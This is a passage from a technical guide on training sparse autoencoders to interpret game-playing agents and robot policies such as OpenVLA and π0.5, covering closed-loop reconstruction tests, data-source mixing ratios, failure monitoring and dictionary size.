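where pᵢ and qᵢ are the frequencies of feature i in the ordinary and varied states, aᵢ is its strength and dᵢ its direction. This sum includes every feature whose frequency changed, so the researcher still has to find the parts that hardly vary during ordinary play.

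Editing latents cannot test a constant feature. Jin and colleagues, for example, reconstruct a policy's activation with and without the changed latents, then add the difference to the original activation. The bias is the same in both reconstructions, so it cancels. To find out whether the agent depends on the feature, the researcher has to subtract the feature's direction from the activations while the agent acts.

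### Letting the agent act on reconstructions

The tests so far look for features the researcher has thought of. *Closed-loop substitution* checks the whole reconstruction at once. At every step, the researcher replaces the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and the rest of the network uses x̂ to choose an action. If the SAE has kept everything the agent needs, the agent should perform as well as before.

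This test is harder to pass than a comparison on recorded frames because errors can compound, as they do in imitation learning. A small reconstruction error can change an action, and the new action can lead to a state that the SAE never trained on.

Jin and colleagues ran this test on OpenVLA and π0.5 in the LIBERO simulator. They recorded 50 rollouts of each policy on each task and trained a separate SAE for every layer and set of tasks. These are some of the averages:

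| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Live latents | Success without the SAE | Success with the SAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

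OpenVLA almost always failed when SAE reconstructions replaced its middle-layer activations, even though the reconstructions explained over 99% of the variance. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested, although some of its SAEs explained less of the variance.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA describes each action with seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 bins. A small error can push a token into a different bin, and a change at an early layer has more layers in which to grow. In the failed runs, the robot's actions typically shrank to almost zero. Once it stopped moving, its camera image stayed the same, and nothing prompted it to start again. π0.5 produces a continuous sequence of actions, which small errors disturb less.

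Grant and colleagues found further evidence for this explanation. With SAEs in the original OpenVLA, success was 0% at every layer except the last. With SAEs in OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone but outputs continuous actions, success was 99.2%. However, OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight steps of movement at a time, so the action bins may not account for the whole difference.

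Variance explained also counts variation that has no effect on the next action, so it can stay high even when an SAE loses information the agent needs. The SAEs trained on averaged tokens explained over 95% of the variance, yet they ruined π0.5's performance in Grant and colleagues' tests.

These results don't isolate the effect of the training data, because Jin and colleagues trained every SAE on the policy's own rollouts and had no other data source to compare. The π0.5 SAEs passed the test with the same number of rollouts per task as the OpenVLA SAEs. The two policies also differed in architecture, and their SAEs differed in dictionary size and share of live latents. OpenVLA's tokens may have landed in the wrong bins on the first steps, in states much like those in the training data.

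The researcher could also run the substitution on recorded frames without carrying out the resulting actions. If many actions change, the SAE is already failing on familiar states. Another experiment would be to record the states the robot reaches during substitution, including the stalled ones, run them through the unmodified network, and train a new SAE on those activations together with the original data. A control SAE would get the same number of extra frames from ordinary rollouts. If only the SAE trained on the new states restored the policy's performance, the missing states were part of the problem.

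Editing individual latents raises the same difficulty, because a long edit can lead the agent into unfamiliar states. Jin and colleagues turned off one latent in π0.5's action expert on each of 12 tasks, starting from arrangements where the normal policy succeeded. Success was 16.7% with the latent off for the whole run, 71.1% with it off for only the last 30 steps before the normal finishing time, and 83.9% with it off for only the last 10. A shorter edit gives the agent less time to reach unfamiliar states, but it also interferes with fewer decisions, so we can't tell from these results how much each effect contributes to the higher success rate.

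### The case for using only the agent's own play

A researcher who wants to explain what the agent ordinarily does has good reason to train the autoencoder only on ordinary play, where each state appears as often as the agent encounters it. A feature that never occurs in those recordings cannot have influenced the actions the researcher wants to explain, and a latent for it may displace a more useful one. States from outside ordinary play can also draw attention to the network's responses to situations it handles badly, such as the inflated reward estimates that Witty and colleagues found.

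On ordinary CoinRun levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" predict the same actions, so a single latent for both predicts the agent's next move as well as two would. Splitting it would make the dictionary larger without improving its description of ordinary play.

If the feature of interest occurs in ordinary play, even rarely, recording more of that play may be the best way to find it. Hilton and colleagues' agent failed about one level in 200, so 10,000 ordinary levels would include about 50 failures. Unlike states from a generator, those would be the agent's real failures, at their real frequency.

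The argument is weaker when someone wants to know why the agent acts as it does. A person who sees the joint latent activate near coins might label it "coin" and expect the agent to stop for a coin halfway through the level, but Langosco and colleagues' agent would usually run past it. The label fits every ordinary recording, so only levels unlike the recorded ones can show that it is wrong. The argument is also weaker if ordinary use might change, for example because a new version of the game moves the coins.

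A researcher can still keep the SAE's training data purely on-policy and use varied states only for testing. That way, the varied states don't take up latents the SAE would otherwise use for ordinary play. If the edited frames show that one latent covers both the coin and the end of the level, the researcher can label it "coin at the end of the level" and may not need to train another SAE.

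## Mixing the sources

A researcher who only wants to explain ordinary play can train the dictionary on the agent's own play and keep other states for testing. If the dictionary should also have latents for failures, or for behaviour the agent has not yet shown, the training data must include other states, and the researcher has to decide how many. Nobody appears to have compared mixtures for an agent, so the researcher has to rely on experiments with language models, the practice of a few robot studies and calculations from the loss.

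### The order of work

1. State what the dictionary is for: explaining ordinary play, monitoring for failure, or auditing for behaviour not yet seen.
2. Record ordinary play under the action rule that users will apply, and keep these recordings as a fixed base.
3. List the situations that matter but are rare in the base, such as a coin behind the player or an object slipping from the gripper.
4. Choose a source for each situation, for example random bursts for recoveries, a training log for old mistakes, or a generator for combinations the agent never produces.
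5. Set each source's share of the training data.
6. Tag every activation with its source, episode, step, task and outcome.
7. Train SAEs with several random seeds.
8. Test them on new episodes from each source separately.
9. Change the shares or the dictionary size where a test fails, and train again.

Before training, the researcher should subtract the average activation of the whole mixture from every activation. Subtracting each source's own average instead would erase a feature that is present in every ordinary state and in no generated one.

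Tagging the activations makes it possible to sort the latents afterwards. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes storing a robot policy's activations with the outcome of each rollout, then separating latents associated with failure from those associated with success. Tagging each state's source matters just as much. If a latent is active in 1% of generated states and one in a million ordinary states, and generated states make up 10% of the data, then 99.9% of its activations come from generated states, and anyone who names it from its strongest examples will probably never see an ordinary state.

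Testing each source separately matters because an average can hide a poor result. If ordinary play makes up 90% of the data and the SAE explains 97% of its variance, the overall figure can be 95% even though the figure for generated states is only 77%. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), unfamiliar inputs to a language model activate more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents, so reconstruction error is the measure to check.

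### How large a share

If generated states make up a share α of the data, a feature with rate p in ordinary play and rate q in generated states has an overall frequency of

(1 − α)p + αq

Suppose a feature occurs in one ordinary state in a million and in 1% of generated states. If generated states make up 10% of the training data, the feature's frequency rises to about one in a thousand, and a latent for it lowers the loss about a thousand times as much as it would with ordinary states alone. A feature that occurs only in ordinary play becomes 10% less frequent.

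That loss matters for features that barely qualified for a latent. Under the pattern Templeton and colleagues measured, a dictionary with 2,048 live latents would have a 50% chance of including the rare feature at a 5% share. At a 10% share, the dictionary would need about 11% more live latents (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11) to keep its ordinary features.

Separating two features can take a larger share. Suppose they occur together in 20% of ordinary states and never apart. In generated states they occur together 5% of the time, and each occurs alone 15% of the time. In the mixture, they occur together at rate c = 0.2 − 0.15α, and each occurs alone at rate r = 0.15α. Two separate latents have a lower loss than one joint latent when r/c is above about 0.06, so the share must satisfy

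0.15α > 0.06(0.2 − 0.15α)

which gives α > 0.012/0.159, or about 7.5%.

Absorption, in which a joint latent is combined with a latent for one of the two features, can still give a lower loss than separate latents at that share. It does so until r/c reaches about 0.12, which takes a share of about 14%. These figures assume λ = 0.1, features of equal strength and training that reaches the minimum, so they are a rough guide. A researcher could start with a share of 15% to 20% and check the result with edited frames.

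A source's share of the loss may also differ from its share of the frames. For example, if generated states make up 10% of the frames and their activations are 25% longer than ordinary ones, their squared length is 56% greater, and they supply about 15% of the total squared length.

### Explaining ordinary play

For this purpose, each state should count as often as it occurs in use, and even recordings of the agent's own behavior may not match those frequencies. Suppose half of a robot's attempts fail, and a failed attempt runs for 520 steps while a successful one ends after 260. Two-thirds of the frames then come from failed attempts. If people would normally stop a failing robot early, the recordings overrepresent failure. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulated OpenVLA attempts, the failure took up 64% to 66% of a failed attempt's frames. It took up only 9% to 14% on a physical robot whose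 operator stopped it about two seconds after it went wrong.

*Importance weights* correct this, as they did for prioritised replay, by multiplying the loss for each state by

frequency in use / frequency in the training data

The weights can also correct for too many recordings of one level. But if a researcher adds generated states and then weights everything back to its ordinary frequency, a one-in-a-million feature counts as one in a million again and gets no larger share of the dictionary.

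### Monitoring for failure

A monitor needs latents for what the network represents when an attempt goes wrong. The best source is the agent's own failures.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* describes 500 attempts by the robot policy OpenVLA at ten simulated tasks, with 50 starting arrangements for each task. The policy acted greedily and succeeded 51.6% of the time, so the researchers had plenty of failures without oversampling. They averaged the first layer's activations over the image tokens and used the averages from all 500 attempts to train a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, 64 of them active at a time.

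They then trained a simple classifier on the latents' recent activity to predict whether an attempt would fail. On 95 held-out attempts, it scored an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for a classifier trained on the original activations. (AUROC is the probability of ranking a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is chance.) The SAE had therefore kept most of the information about the outcome.

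A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery was still possible, the researchers restored saved simulator states from failed attempts and let the policy continue four times from each, sampling its actions. They defined the *point of no return* as the earliest tested state from which no continuation succeeded, provided that none succeeded from any later tested state either. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the latents and 0.65 for the original activations, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. At the strictest of three alarm thresholds, the monitor gave a timely warning in 33% of failures and a false alarm in 14% of successes.

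An alarm with those rates would be much less useful for an agent that seldom fails. If the agent failed once in every 200 attempts, 1,000 attempts would produce about 139 false alarms and fewer than two timely warnings. A researcher can oversample failures to train the SAE, but should choose the alarm threshold using attempts in which failures occur at their natural frequency.

Some of the latents linked to failure may mainly identify a difficult task. The researchers examined the 30 attempts in which each latent responded most strongly. For three of the five latents most associated with failure, all 30 attempts came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, and 29 of them failed. The policy succeeded at that task only 12% of the time, so 30 random attempts at it would include about 26 failures. Latent 480 is more convincing as a sign of failure, because its 29 failures came from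 four tasks. It was most active when the arm had almost stopped near its target.

The continuations from restored states could also supply training data. When one succeeds and another fails from the same state, the task and layout are identical, so comparing them gives more information about the failure itself. The researchers used these continuations only to estimate whether the robot could recover.

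### Auditing for behaviour not yet seen

If an auditor can name the topic, oversampling it may be enough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a preliminary example. The company's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal materials more generally. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the general training mix, the latent that best predicted harmful biology requests responded to discussion of modifying pathogens. The team did not report what share of the mix was synthetic or whether the dictionary lost other latents.

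An auditor looking for unknown behaviour has no specific topic to oversample, so they need varied data. One option is to keep half the data on-policy and divide the rest equally among a complete training log, random bursts, states from human play and generated levels. Each of these four sources then makes up 12.5% of the data, and a feature found in 1% of one of them has an overall frequency of at least one in 800.

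Each version of the agent also makes up a share of the training log. In Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, every training batch supplied 128 games, so each version contributed the same number. A log with a fixed number of steps per version would weight short and long games differently.

*AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a similar mixture for training an agent to play the card game Slay the Spire 2. For half of the data, the agent played on from states reconstructed from human runs. A quarter came from fights that began in the agent's own saved states, and a quarter from complete runs. The program selected human states more often if their decks had cards the agent had rarely played. The human data made the agent's strategies more varied but did not make it significantly stronger. The same method could provide an SAE with data on how the agent itself responds to unfamiliar situations.

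A researcher can test an audit dictionary by leaving one source out of its training data. If an SAE trained without generated levels still preserves known features in them, it may also do so in other unfamiliar situations. Success would be weaker evidence if the generated levels resembled the training levels.

### One dictionary or several

A researcher can train one SAE on the whole mixture, fine-tune a general SAE on specialized data, train a second SAE on the errors of the first, or train a separate SAE for each source. The available comparisons of these methods use language models.

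*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) adapted an SAE trained on general web text to speeches from UN debates, using 1 billion tokens for each method. A second SAE received the original activation x but learned to predict the first SAE's error, x − x̂. The final reconstruction was the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time. It had no decoder bias, so it added nothing when its latents were inactive.

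| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | Active latents, UN debates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original SAE | 71.9% | 69.5% | 56 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 51.5% | 85.0% | 50 |
| Second SAE trained on errors | 71.9% | 77.4% | 61 |
| New latents added to the original SAE | 71.6% | 77.4% | 64 |

Fine-tuning worked best on the debates but badly damaged performance on general text. The second SAE gained about half as much on the debates and did not hurt performance elsewhere. Adding the same number of new latents and training only those did almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from leaving the old latents unchanged. The second SAE also balanced performance on general and special text better than fine-tuning on mixtures of the two.

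The second SAE needed a lot of data, however. With fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, though this interference had almost disappeared after 200 million. An agent's rare failures may not supply nearly enough frames.

A smaller experiment on the language model Gemma 2B used textbooks from several school and college subjects, with 1 million to 10 million tokens for each. Fine-tuning a general SAE and training a small SAE from scratch both preserved the model's performance slightly better than training a second SAE on the general SAE's errors. But the fine-tuned latents were almost the same as the originals and had the same interpretations. The second SAE's latents activated less often on web text and were less similar to the originals. In a blind test on mathematics and biology, two raters judged them more specific to the subject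 than the small SAE's latents.

Fine-tuning barely changed the latents in this experiment, but it changed Koriagin and colleagues' SAE enough to ruin its performance on general text. They used at least 100 times as much special data, which probably explains much of the difference.

A second SAE is poorly suited to separating merged features. Suppose the first SAE has one joint latent for u and w, and a generated state contains only u. At λ = 0.1, the first SAE reconstructs the state as 0.46u + 0.46w, leaving an error of 0.54u − 0.46w. The second SAE will tend to learn this correction, which is roughly "u without w", while the joint latent stays unchanged. A single SAE trained on the mixture could learn u and w separately.

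An SAE trained on a single source can describe that source well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than general SAEs of the same size. Most of the examples were multiple-choice exam questions, so part of the gain may come from the question format.

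However, separate SAEs have no latents in common. Mai and colleagues trained one for each robot policy and type of activation, then compared the proportions of memorised, reactive and predictive latents. Separate SAEs are adequate for that kind of summary, but following one latent from ordinary play into failure requires a shared dictionary. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that combining the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to combining their features. The combined dictionary may contain several copies of any feature the sources share.

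### Scarce examples and repeated frames

Suppose a researcher has 900,000 ordinary frames and 1,000 failure frames, and wants failures to count for 10% of the data. Each failure frame needs a weight of 100. A standard estimate of the effective number of examples is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which gives about 92,000 here, even though there are 901,000 frames. The weighting also magnifies anything peculiar to those few failures, such as the lighting in one attempt.

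Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, found a similar problem when they fine-tuned a general SAE on physics text. Repeated passes over a small set of examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format. They got better results by using 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search a large web collection for 13.9 million tokens of related text. The resulting SAE had latents associated with more of the rare physics terms than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection. A researcher studying an agent could similarly search a complete training log for states whose activations resemble those in known failures.

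Muhamed and colleagues also tested a *tilted* loss, which replaces the average over N examples with

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and t sets the strength of the tilt. Training then gives each example a weight proportional to exp(tLᵢ). At t = 2, an example whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times its weight. This helped the SAE detect rare concepts at some cost in precise control over them. With agents it carries another risk, because impossible generated states may have the highest losses of all.

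Near-duplicate frames can give a state a large weight by accident. If a stalled arm produces 300 identical frames, deleting 299 of them cuts that state's frequency by a factor of 300. Keeping one copy with a weight of 300 leaves the loss unchanged and saves computation. The weighted copy is better for explaining ordinary play. For monitoring or auditing, the length of the stall may not matter, so deleting the duplicates is reasonable.

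The researcher should compare activations as well as images, since two nearly identical screens may differ in the one object that matters. No agent study appears to have measured how removing near-duplicates changes a dictionary. The closest evidence comes from language models, where Ghosh and colleagues compared random and spread-out samples.

### Splitting by episode

If frames from the same episode appear in both the training and test data, the test data mostly repeat the training data. A latent that memorised one episode, like some of those Swann and colleagues found, can then appear general. Ahmed and colleagues used alternate frames to train their OpenVLA dictionaries and choose names, but checked the names on new episodes. On one set of tasks, the unexplained variance rose from 19.5% on the training frames to 22.3% for unseen starting arrangements. A test on neighbouring frames would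 probably have missed this difference.

The SAE in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* was trained on the 95 attempts used to test the classifier. It never received the outcomes, so it could not memorise which attempts failed, but its latents might still describe those attempts better than new ones. Retraining it on only the other 405 attempts would show how much this overlap matters. Cao and colleagues avoided the overlap for their Othello dictionaries by scoring them on 1,000 held-out games.

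Sometimes even an episode is too small a unit for splitting the data. Both frames in an edited pair should go on the same side of the split, as should all continuations from one restored state. If the aim is to generalise to new levels, all episodes from one level should also stay on the same side.

### Dictionary size

A more varied mixture contains more features, but a larger dictionary does not always provide more usable latents. Jin and colleagues gave each of their OpenVLA SAEs 32,768 latents, 16 times as many as each of their SAEs for the backbone of π0.5, but most of the OpenVLA latents in the deeper layers were dead. Researchers should therefore count the live latents for each source before making the dictionary larger.

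A practical target is a dictionary large enough to reconstruct ordinary play as well as an SAE trained only on that play. Larger dictionaries tend to show more absorption, so the edited-frame tests need repeating after each change in size. If the purpose is narrow, limiting the data may work better than adding latents, as it did for O'Neill and colleagues.

### Suggested starting points

Language-model experiments support adding data on a missing topic, protecting old latents while training new ones, and avoiding repeated passes over a few examples. Robot experiments support testing on new episodes. The advice on separating features, weighting duplicates and enlarging the dictionary to compensate for mixing sources comes mainly from calculations based on the training loss. The percentages below are judgements informed by the same calculations, and nobody has tested them on an agent.

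| Purpose | Suggested mix | Main risk | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining ordinary play | 100% on-policy, weighted to match use | One latent covers features that always coincide | Edited frames kept out of training |
| Monitoring for failure | 70–80% ordinary attempts and 20–30% extra failures and near misses; no extra failures if they are already common | Latents identify a task or a single attempt instead of a failure | New episodes, compared within each task, with alarms set at the natural failure rate |
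| Auditing for behaviour not yet seen | About 50% on-policy, with the rest divided among a training log, random bursts, human states and generated states | Impossible or irrelevant states take up latents | A source left out of training, and a count of latents active only on generated states |
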